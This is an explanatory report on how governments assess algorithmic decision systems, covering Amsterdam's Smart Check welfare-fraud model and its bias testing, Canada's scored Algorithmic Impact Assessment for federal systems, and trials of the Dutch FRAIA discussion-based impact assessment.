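In late 2021 the project team presented the model to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members drawn from welfare recipients and interest groups. The council advised the city to stop in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council considered the model's use of year of birth at the time discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

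The city removed year of birth and some other variables, then continued the project. This addressed the objection about age but not the one about proportionality, which no change to the variables could resolve. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

### How the city defined bias

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the city's developers a decision tree for choosing a measure of bias. If a system can hurt the people it selects, as a fraud investigation can, the tree directs developers to wrong flags, meaning flags on people who needed no investigation. They must then decide what to divide the wrong flags by:

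- The **wrongful-flag share** divides them by everyone in the group. It gives the chance that the model will wrongly flag a random member of the group.
- The **false discovery rate** divides them by all the flags in the group. It shows how unreliable a flag is.
- The **false positive rate** divides them by everyone in the group who needed no investigation. It gives an innocent person's risk.

Amsterdam chose the wrongful-flag share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The measure is also practical because it does not require knowing how many unflagged people had made errors, which an agency rarely finds out. The handbook sets no pass mark and recommends that each project choose its own threshold.

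These measures can conflict with each other and with equal selection rates, which New York's impact ratios are used to check. Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply. In Group A, 20 applications contain real errors, and in Group B, 60 do. The table shows how the model treats Group A and three ways it might treat Group B.

| | Group A | Group B, case 1 | Group B, case 2 | Group B, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
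| Right flags + wrong flags | 18 + 12 | 18 + 12 | 24 + 6 | 9 + 6 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Wrongful-flag share | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

In case 1, the model selects both groups at the same rate and its flags are equally reliable, but an innocent person in Group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group A. To bring that risk down to 15%, the model can wrongly flag only six people in Group B. If it still flags 30 people in that group, its flags are more reliable for Group B than for Group A (case 2). If its flags stay equally reliable, it can flag only 15 people in Group B (case 3).

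In general, if *s* is a group's selection rate, *d* its false discovery rate and *p* the share of its members with real errors, the false positive rate is *sd*/(1 − *p*). Two groups with the same *s* and *d* but different *p* must have different false positive rates, unless the model flags no one wrongly. The city's measure is *sd*, so it can be equal in both groups, as in case 1, even when innocent people in one group are much more likely to be flagged.

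The first version of Smart Check appeared biased against different groups depending on the fairness measure used. By Lighthouse Reports' figures, it flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, and its false positive rates were 44% and 26%, respectively. These three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so the model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate.

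A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even though perfect equality on every measure is mathematically impossible. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing one kind of bias invariably increases another.

### The first test and the correction

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model's wrongful-flag share was 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, nearly twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women.

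The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. A case's weight is the expected share of cases with the same group and outcome, if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose 1,000 training cases are half Western and half non-Western, and 600 were worth investigating, of which 250 were Western and 350 non-Western. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 300 cases worth investigating. Each of the 250 Western cases therefore gets a weight of 300/250, or 1.2, and each of the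 350 non-Western cases gets 300/350, or about 0.86. Among the 400 cases not worth investigating, the non-Western ones get the higher weight.

After reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this gap, which the city had never looked for, also grew.

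Whether reweighting removes a bias or creates one depends on whether the labels are accurate. If officials had judged migrants too harshly, giving those judgements less weight would partly undo the harm. If the groups really differed, reweighting would move errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues showed the second outcome on simulated data with accurate labels. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group where cases were more common. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. Amsterdam could not tell which situation it was in, because its labels came from the officials whose judgement was in doubt.

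The city had some warning that such corrections can fall short. A researcher working at the city in 2020 had found that fairness formulas do not always work as promised and that much depends on the original data, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still treat migrant women unfairly.

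City staff were nevertheless optimistic. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city wrote in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes that claim and omits the pilot's results.

### The live pilot

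The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, starting in April according to the city's accounts and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Who received more wrong flags | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model, before use | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
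| Reweighted model, before use | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Comparison is difficult partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The less favourable finding is better supported, because Lighthouse Reports had detailed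 counts from the pilot and published its method.

The training data probably explains the extra flags. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserved investigation will give scores that are too high when few applications do. If the true share among new applicants was 7%, and the city made no adjustment, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9% chance that the application deserved investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

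The reversal in the direction of bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22% more women than men, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.64, so the model might not have treated the sexes differently. The same percentage gap across many more wrong flags would be unlikely to be chance. This uncertainty may be why the city called its analysis inconclusive while the journalists reported a new bias.

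Investigators may also have affected the figures, because a flag counted as wrong only if they found no reason to investigate. If they searched non-Dutch people's applications harder, they would find more problems, and the model would seem to make fewer mistakes about non-Dutch applicants. This explanation would also fit the caseworkers' results, but nobody has tested it.

Tests before the pilot showed that a model trained on the city's past investigations made unequal errors, and that reweighting could correct one of those inequalities on cases the city already had. They did not show that the correction would hold for new applicants, and the pilot showed that it could not be relied on to do so. The pilot did not show whether the problem came from the correction itself, a change in who applied, the investigators' judgements or chance.

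### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 De Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing. In April 2024 the city council backed the alderman's decision. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

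No test could have given the alderman certainty. A large enough sample can show that a gap is probably smaller than some limit, but the city had no agreed limit. Even an agreed limit on wrongful flags might not have settled the legal question. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A Dutch technical agreement on methods for testing profiling algorithms is in development.

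### Whether the safeguards worked

The safeguards arguably worked, since the city found a bias before anyone suffered from it, tried a correction, tested it on a limited number of applications and stopped when the results were poor. The Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, by contrast, did harm for years. But neither the reviews by Deloitte and the data protection bodies nor the bias test on the corrected model stopped Smart Check. A politician ended it only after a live trial in which some people faced needless investigations.

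Critics reply that the tests could not settle whether the city should build such a system at all. The Participation Council's argument about proportionality did not depend on the pilot's results, and the city could have ruled on it in 2022. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

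The critics are right that a bias test cannot determine whether profiling is justified, but the tests produced evidence relevant to that decision. Without the tests, the city would not have known that its caseworkers' errors were also unequal, or that the model's advantage over the caseworkers was doubtful. If the model had been clearly more accurate and fairer than the caseworkers, the council's argument would have been harder to sustain, though someone who objects to profiling on principle would still have rejected the model.

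That disagreement continues. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow governments to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*, an article for the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

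## Canada's scored impact assessment for government systems

Amsterdam completed several impact assessments for Smart Check, but the city still had to decide how to act on them. Canada's federal government leaves its departments less choice. A department that wants to automate decisions about people answers a questionnaire, and its score determines which safeguards it must adopt. Because every department answers the same questions, the tool is closer to a standard than most impact assessments. But it sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness, and a department can go ahead even with the highest score.

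### Who must complete the assessment, and when

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The Board's staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat, maintain the questionnaire.

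The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, paying a benefit and hiring a public servant. The system does not have to use AI. Handwritten rules count if they replace or assist human judgement, and so does software that only summarises a file for the officer who decides. Software that sorts applications by age or province, as legislation prescribes, does not count, because applying such a rule takes no judgement.

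The directive does not cover some large users of automation. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute, and the Canadian Armed Forces do not meet the legal definition of a department. National security systems are also exempt, though the government urges departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. A system that predates April 2020 is exempt until its owner changes it significantly, for instance by using it on a new group of people. Research is exempt, but a pilot that affects real applicants is not, so Amsterdam's live pilot would have needed an assessment under Canadian rules. Departments can also ask an internal review board to excuse them from particular requirements.

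The assistant deputy minister (a senior civil servant) in charge of the programme, or another official named by the head of the department, is responsible for the assessment. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It must publish the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data, before it starts using the system. It must then review and update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish information on how well the system is meeting its objectives.

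### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, which cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk. Some questions require only a description, while the others offer a choice of answers, each worth a fixed number of points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance, lists the maximum score for each area.

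| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, including how long those effects would last and how reversible they would be. The data questions cover matters such as personal information and security classification. A department earns mitigation points for measures such as keeping an audit trail, offering a way to challenge decisions and protecting privacy.

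The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from this score only if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points (currently 62 of 77). The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

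A system with 91 risk points, or 54% of the maximum, stays at level III if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, its score falls to 91 × 0.85 = 77.35, or 46% of the maximum, which is level II. The deduction is 15% of the score, not 15 percentage points, which would have lowered it to 39%.

Only systems near the bottom of a level can move down this way. A system with a raw score above about 59% of the maximum stays in level III or higher however much mitigation the department does, because 85% of 59% is just over 50%. Because of the 80% threshold, a department with 61 mitigation points gets the same score reduction as one with 20, which is none.

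A department cannot lower its level simply by adopting the safeguards that the level requires. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties that varied by level in the 2023 version of the directive, before the June 2025 amendments. Under the current guidance, peer review and human involvement still depend on the level.

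| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
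| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The reviewers may be academics, researchers at non-governmental organisations, contractors or government experts. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At level II and above, the department must also study how the system's effects differ by gender and other aspects of identity.

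Moving from level II to level III makes the biggest practical difference, because at level III a person must make every final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. In the worked example, one mitigation point determines whether those two requirements apply.

At every level, a department must also have a process in place before launch for testing its data and model for unintended bias. The directive does not prescribe a measure of bias, a test method or a pass mark. A department could therefore comply by using any of the measures that gave conflicting results in Amsterdam.

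### A published assessment of work-permit software

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) assessed two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in the country. One handles permits for recent graduates and the other permit extensions. IRCC published the result on 25 September 2023, according to the Open Government Portal.

Both tools apply rules written by staff and use no machine learning. They sort applications by complexity and can approve eligibility for routine ones, but they can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. Officers assess eligibility for the rest, check all applicants for admissibility, including security, and make every final decision.

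IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the two tools a joint score of 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points. The questionnaire was shorter then. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. On that scale, the tools' risk score was 41%, which is level II. Two more mitigation points would have qualified the tools for the deduction but would not have changed their level.

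The document shows the points for each answer, so a reader can see where the 52 came from:

- Questions about data contributed 22 points. Of these, four were for using personal information, four for drawing on several sources and four for connecting to other IT systems.
- Five questions about effects on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment contributed five points in total. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five, which is worth one point each.
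- The remaining 25 points came from questions about the project and the decision, including four because the stakes of the decisions were "very high".

An applicant can learn from this document that the department wanted to reduce a backlog that had grown during the pandemic, and that the data include records from the border agency, law enforcement bodies and foreign governments. It also explains what happens to an application that a tool does not approve.

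But IRCC withholds from applicants the rules that classify an application as routine, and the spreadsheets that show officers each result, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. It still answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", and so received no points for secrecy. Perhaps staff thought the question was about commercial secrets. Another department with the same policy could reasonably have answered "Yes".

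The answers about risk also give no figures for how many applications the tools approve, how often officers disagree with them, or whether approval rates differ by nationality. IRCC says it continually checks whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the tools, and concludes that this ensures the tools have not introduced bias. The check can find only mistaken approvals, so it misses people whom the tools should have approved but sent to the slower queue. It also treats officers' decisions as correct, although Amsterdam found that its caseworkers' errors were uneven.

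### How approval-only software can disadvantage people

The low impact scores depend on one argument, that tools which cannot refuse anyone do not themselves cause harm. This is partly right, because an applicant whom a tool passes over still gets a full assessment by an officer, as everyone did before. But the tools also determine who waits and who faces closer scrutiny, and both matter to someone whose job depends on a permit.

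Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply from each of two countries. A tool approves the eligibility of 800 applicants from the first country and 400 from the second. Officers assess the rest and refuse 10% from each country, which is 20 people from the first and 60 from the second. Officers make every refusal, but applicants from the second country are three times as likely to be refused because the tool sends more of them to an officer.

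New York's impact ratio would reveal the difference, since the second country's rate of automatic approval is half the first's. Canada's questionnaire asks about such effects but does not require a department to publish the rates. IRCC did not give figures on its tools' effects like those in New York's audits, but it did explain how it used the tools. The audits contain little explanation of how an employer uses a tool.

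In November 2025 IRCC published a more detailed assessment, for a tool that approves the eligibility of routine applications to extend study permits. The tool scored 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points, as Immigration News Canada reported in *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). On the current scale, its risk score is 34% before the mitigation deduction and 29% after it, which is level II either way.

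IRCC wrote that it compares error rates between demographic groups and checks whether any variable stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. These are better tests than checking agreement with officers, but the news report gives no results from them. The tool uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. A decision tree is easy to follow for someone who can see it, but IRCC keeps the rules even from the officers who complete the applications, so that the tool will not influence them. The news report therefore overstates the tool's transparency when it cites the decision tree as a reason to call it highly transparent.

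### Delays and gaps in publication

Nobody can calculate what share of the systems covered by the directive have a published assessment, because the government has no complete list of those systems. By late November 2025, it had released a first version of a public AI register. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, staff assembled the register from existing sources, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Staff would have had less need to search these sources if departments had reliably reported their systems. Even a complete AI register would not show how many systems the directive covers, since the directive applies to some systems that do not use AI and exempts some that do.

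IRCC, one of the more active publishers of these assessments, had released seven by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. The first dated from August 2021, more than a year after the directive became binding on new systems.

IRCC used its visitor-visa software for even longer without a published assessment, about four years. The department began using analytics to sort visa applications from China and India in 2018, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, and published an assessment in January 2022. This was not necessarily a breach, because the directive did not apply to systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modified them, and IRCC published the assessment in the same month that it updated the two models and added a third for all other countries.

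The accompanying peer review was also old. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, prepared it in 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the official record, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

Treasury Board staff have also found weaknesses in the directive during periodic reviews. In the third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments release assessments, complete peer reviews and publish summaries of those reviews before they start using a system. The 2023 version of the directive included these requirements. Before then, the public might not have seen an assessment until the system was already making or shaping decisions.

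To "increase and verify" compliance, the Secretariat proposed in *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. The current guidance requires departments to approve their assessments and cites a reporting clause with the same number as the proposed one, so the Treasury Board apparently adopted both the approval and reporting requirements.

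Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems that predate the 2025 amendments comply with them, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. It is too early to know how many departments met the deadline.

### Departments that score themselves

The department that fills in the questionnaire is usually the one that wants the system, and it has reasons to prefer a low score. IRCC wanted to reduce a backlog, and a level III score would have required approval from the head of the department and barred software from making final decisions. A New York employer has a similar incentive when it decides whether its own hiring tool falls under Local Law 144.

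The tool's design makes it easy to act on that incentive. Staff can repeat the questionnaire as often as they need, according to the help page of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The code is public and attaches points to each answer, as the government explains in its notes for programmers. In the sample question, the code for "Yes" ends in 3 and the code for "No" ends in 0. Anyone can therefore work out which answers would bring a system down a level. But publishing the weights also lets outsiders check the arithmetic and argue about the values.

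The official instruction for uncertain answers is more troubling. A department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it is not cautious for risk questions, because a department that has not found out whether its system harms a particular group scores the same as one that has investigated and found no harm.

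IRCC's tools for work permits, study permit extensions, visitor visas and spouses living in Canada all scored level II. These tools have limited powers, so the scores may be fair. But a department that adjusted its answers to avoid level III would get the same results, and there is no way to tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

The government favours self-assessment partly because much of the expertise needed is inside the department, and an outsider would have to ask for it. The Secretariat recommends that departments complete the questionnaire as a team, with expertise in the people affected, the department's processes, the data and the system's design. It also wants the first assessment done at the start of design, when the result can still change the system and an outside auditor would have nothing to test yet. It intends the duties to be proportionate to the system's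 impact, so that a minor tool does not face the same process as one that decides who may enter the country.

Those are good reasons for the department to answer first, but they do not explain why no one else has to check its answers. Peer review could provide that check, but the directive's 2023 text asked experts to review the system and did not mention the questionnaire. The Secretariat proposed adding the questionnaire to the review in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Even with that change, no one would have to check the answers for level I systems, which need no peer review, and an overly favourable score could wrongly place a system in that level.

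The reviewer is sometimes another part of the federal government. Shared Services Canada, which provides IT to other federal departments, wrote the review summary that accompanies IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor-record applications. Another federal body may have the right expertise and no stake in the system, but its review reassures outsiders less than a university's would.

### Whether the points measure impact

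The points that make up a score of 52 are judgements about how much each answer should matter, rather than measurements. In the 2023 questionnaire, a connection to another IT system added as many points as very high stakes for the people affected. Connections create risks because errors and security breaches can spread through them, but no published evidence shows that the two risks are equal, or that systems with higher scores cause more harm.

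Adding up the points also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. On the current scale, a system that received every available point for its impact, the type of decision and the project, and none for anything else, would score 82 of 169, or 49%, which is level II. A real system of this kind would probably use personal data and gain enough points to reach level III. With ten more points it would have 92, or 54%, but a good mitigation score would reduce that to 46%, which is level II again. The published formula has no rule that a "very high" effect on people's rights must lead to a higher level.

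Mitigation points can offset one another in the same way. A department that earned no points for consultation could still earn 67 for other measures, five more than it needs for the deduction. It could therefore lower its level without any credit for consulting the people affected. Their involvement is central to the discussion-based assessments that Dutch public bodies and the NHS have tried.

Defenders of the tool can reply that it does not need to be precise, because it only sorts systems into four broad levels and most small errors will not change a system's level. The work-permit tools support this, since a critic would have to disagree strongly with the department's answers to change the result. If each step from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" is worth one point, answering "moderate" to all five questions about effects would have raised the score from 52 to 57, or 45%,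 which is still level II. Answering "very high" to all five would have raised it to 67, or 53%, which is level III.

A single answer can be worth four points, so it is more likely to change the level of a system near a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists an employment insurance model that received 30 points and was placed in level I. If the department used the older 126-point scale, that score is 24%, and two or three more points, depending on how the tool rounds, would have put the model in level II. The department would then have had to obtain a peer review and notify the public.

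Readers who compare scores from different years also need to know which version of the questionnaire each department used. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the Secretariat's staff call the questionnaire a work in progress, and the maximum risk score has since risen from 126 to 169. A score of 52 was 41% of the older maximum and would be 31% of the current one, although the same system would probably collect more points from the additional questions.

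Oduro, Moss and Metcalf argue in *Obligations to assess* (2022), a study of US and EU proposals, that impact assessment depends on people being able to contest the facts and the methods of measurement until they reach a reasonably stable agreement. Canada's questions and weights are public, so people can contest them in this way. But the weights came from consultation, which can't by itself show whether two departments would give the same system the same score.

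The questionnaire's consistency would be fairly easy to test. Two teams could complete it separately for the same 20 or 30 systems, and the Secretariat could publish how often they chose the same level. No such comparison appears to have been published. Testing whether the levels predict harm would take longer, because it requires records of what happens after launch. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would have departments document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule a system. If departments published those records, researchers could find out whether level III systems cause more problems than level I systems, and which questions had predicted those problems.

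## Impact assessment by discussion: trials in Dutch government and the NHS

In the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), a group of colleagues discusses a list of questions, records the answers it agrees on, and advises the responsible official whether to use an algorithm and on what conditions. It produces no score, unlike Canada's questionnaire, which scores a department's answers. A British design from 2022 would add patients and members of the public to a similar discussion, held before developers could use National Health Service (NHS) data.

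### The questions and the people at the table

Utrecht University developed FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 and revised it in February 2026. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) divides the current version into four parts. The first covers why the organisation wants the algorithm and what legal basis it has. The second covers the data, the type of algorithm and its accuracy. The third covers how staff will use the output and whom it will affect. The fourth covers fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The assessment ends with an exercise in weighing all the interests together.

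The group should have four to seven members, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. A companion guide by the same team, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), recommends that at least two people present understand the technology, so that the others do not depend on one person's account. It also recommends a discussion leader with no stake in the project. Interest groups or citizens' representatives can join the sessions or contribute separately, but the core team does not have to include them.

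In the second part, the team decides for itself, among other things, when the algorithm's quality is good enough and which scores on which measures would show it. For profiling algorithms, it can now consult NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement on testing for bias, which became available in July 2026, according to Digital Government, a Dutch government news site.

### How the group weighs a right against a purpose

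In the fourth part, the group lists the rights that the algorithm might harm or protect, then keeps those it would realistically affect. The lawyer checks whether specific legislation or case law already settles whether the harm is justified. If it does, the group follows the law and goes to the closing exercise. Otherwise, the group judges how serious the interference is by considering how close the affected aspect of the right is to the right's core and how far the algorithm would restrict it.

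| | Limited restriction | Far-reaching restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Less important aspect of the right** | Light | Often medium |
| **Aspect close to the core of the right** | Often medium | Serious |

The more serious the interference, the stronger the case for the algorithm must be. A serious interference is proportionate only if the algorithm will probably be very effective and no other measure is possible. For a minor interference, a small improvement and a brief look at alternatives may be enough. If the group finds the algorithm unreasonable when assessing either effectiveness or necessity, it should stop and start the design again.

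Suppose a town wants to use an algorithm to choose which rented homes to inspect for dangerous overcrowding. Its inspectors can make 500 visits a year. They now follow up complaints and find overcrowding in 75 homes. The algorithm would use floor area, the number of registered residents and past complaints. The town expects it to raise the number of overcrowded homes found to 125, which would reduce the visits that find no overcrowding from 425 to 375.

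In the first part, the group writes that the algorithm's purpose is to find 50 more overcrowded homes a year, and the lawyer identifies the housing law that allows inspections. In the second, the data scientist points out that past complaints partly reflect which neighbours people choose to report, so the algorithm may send inspectors to migrant workers too often. In the third, the group decides that inspectors will see an address but not its score, and that residents will have a simple way to report problems.

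The group then turns to rights. The algorithm could protect tenants' safety, but it could also harm their privacy at home and their right to equal treatment. Suppose the lawyer finds no law or judgment that settles the matter. The group decides that privacy at home is close to the core of the right but that a short visit restricts it only a little, so it rates the interference as medium. It considers finding 50 more unsafe homes a worthwhile gain. It removes past complaints from the data and has the town announce visits by letter. Inspectors may still visit migrant workers more often than others. The group advises a one-year trial, and the responsible official must explicitly accept or reject that risk.

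A second group, which includes a tenants' organisation, could follow the same instructions and reach the opposite answer. Its members know that some migrant workers rent from their employer, and that a worker whose home is found to be overcrowded may lose both home and job. They therefore judge the restriction far-reaching and the interference serious. Three visits in four would still find nothing, and the town has not tried checking landlords' records first. The group concludes that the algorithm fails on both effectiveness and necessity and must be redesigned.

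Neither group has made a mistake. They started with different knowledge of what a visit can lead to, and FRAIA has no fixed weights to reconcile their judgements. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that the final weighing cannot be entirely rational, because it compares unlike things such as cost savings and privacy. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025), a booklet of cases from Utrecht University, warns that the tool yields no ready-made answer.

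### Fifteen trials in 2023

The interior ministry paid for the 15 trials of FRAIA's first version described in *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024). Utrecht University guided eight of them, and so helped to evaluate its own tool. Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government technology specialists, guided the other seven.

All the participants were volunteers. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so it opened the trials to other bodies. Seven municipalities took part, one of them twice, along with two provinces, the tax administration, the military police and others. One participant, the Open State Foundation, is a non-profit, and its trial was unfinished when the report came out. Straatman and colleagues point out that volunteers were likely to view the tool favourably and less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm.

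The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. This was enough for many cases but too short for several. Groups often had time to discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in the abstract. Rijks ICT Gilde told participants beforehand that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment during the trial.

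Participants valued hearing how colleagues in other roles saw the algorithm, and those who had been sceptical said afterwards that the sessions were more useful than they had expected. Some groups found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people in charge, even though no fundamental right was at stake. A form limited to fundamental rights could have missed those problems.

The report names no algorithm that an organisation changed or abandoned as a result. It could hardly have tracked such changes systematically, because the evaluation covered the process and Utrecht University did not normally have access to the completed documents. Almost all the organisations also brought an algorithm they had already built or were using, and changes are harder to make at that stage. The trials show that many officials found the discussion useful, but not that it made any algorithm safer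 or fairer.

Several things went wrong:

- **Choosing a case.** Some organisations could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or affected fundamental rights.
- **Choosing the group.** Sessions had between three and 20 people. Large groups included people who knew little about the case and slowed the discussion, while groups limited to essential staff sometimes lacked anyone to ask critical questions.
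- **Involving suppliers.** Outside developers helped to explain how their algorithms worked, but several said the sessions took a lot of time, for which they would have to charge the client.
- **Knowing when to stop.** Several organisations could not tell when an answer was good enough, and the form had no guidance on this.

Straatman and colleagues saw a risk that organisations would treat the form as a formality. They also insisted that a favourable conclusion does not mean the organisation should go ahead, and that FRAIA is not enough to prove compliance.

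### What organisations wrote down

In a later evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, assessed ten completed forms containing 570 answers in total. All ten used the first version of the form. The interior ministry had invited dozens of organisations, but only five supplied documents. The consultants checked whether each answer addressed the question and was consistent with the rest of the form, but they could not check whether it was true.

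Four forms were of high quality, and the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. In the part on fundamental rights, 35% of answers were incomplete. Groups most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked at alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. The consultants could not tell from three of the forms what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, so they found it hard to judge whether the town or agency needed it.

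People also understood the same question differently. When asked about bias, some groups described the quality of their data, others listed the variables they used, and others discussed discrimination. Some answered a question about data quality by naming who checked the data, without saying what that person had found. A standard could settle some of these differences by defining terms and describing what a sufficient answer contains. The organisations' privacy assessments were more consistently thorough. Staff could get guidance on privacy from data protection authorities, but had little guidance on weighing other rights.

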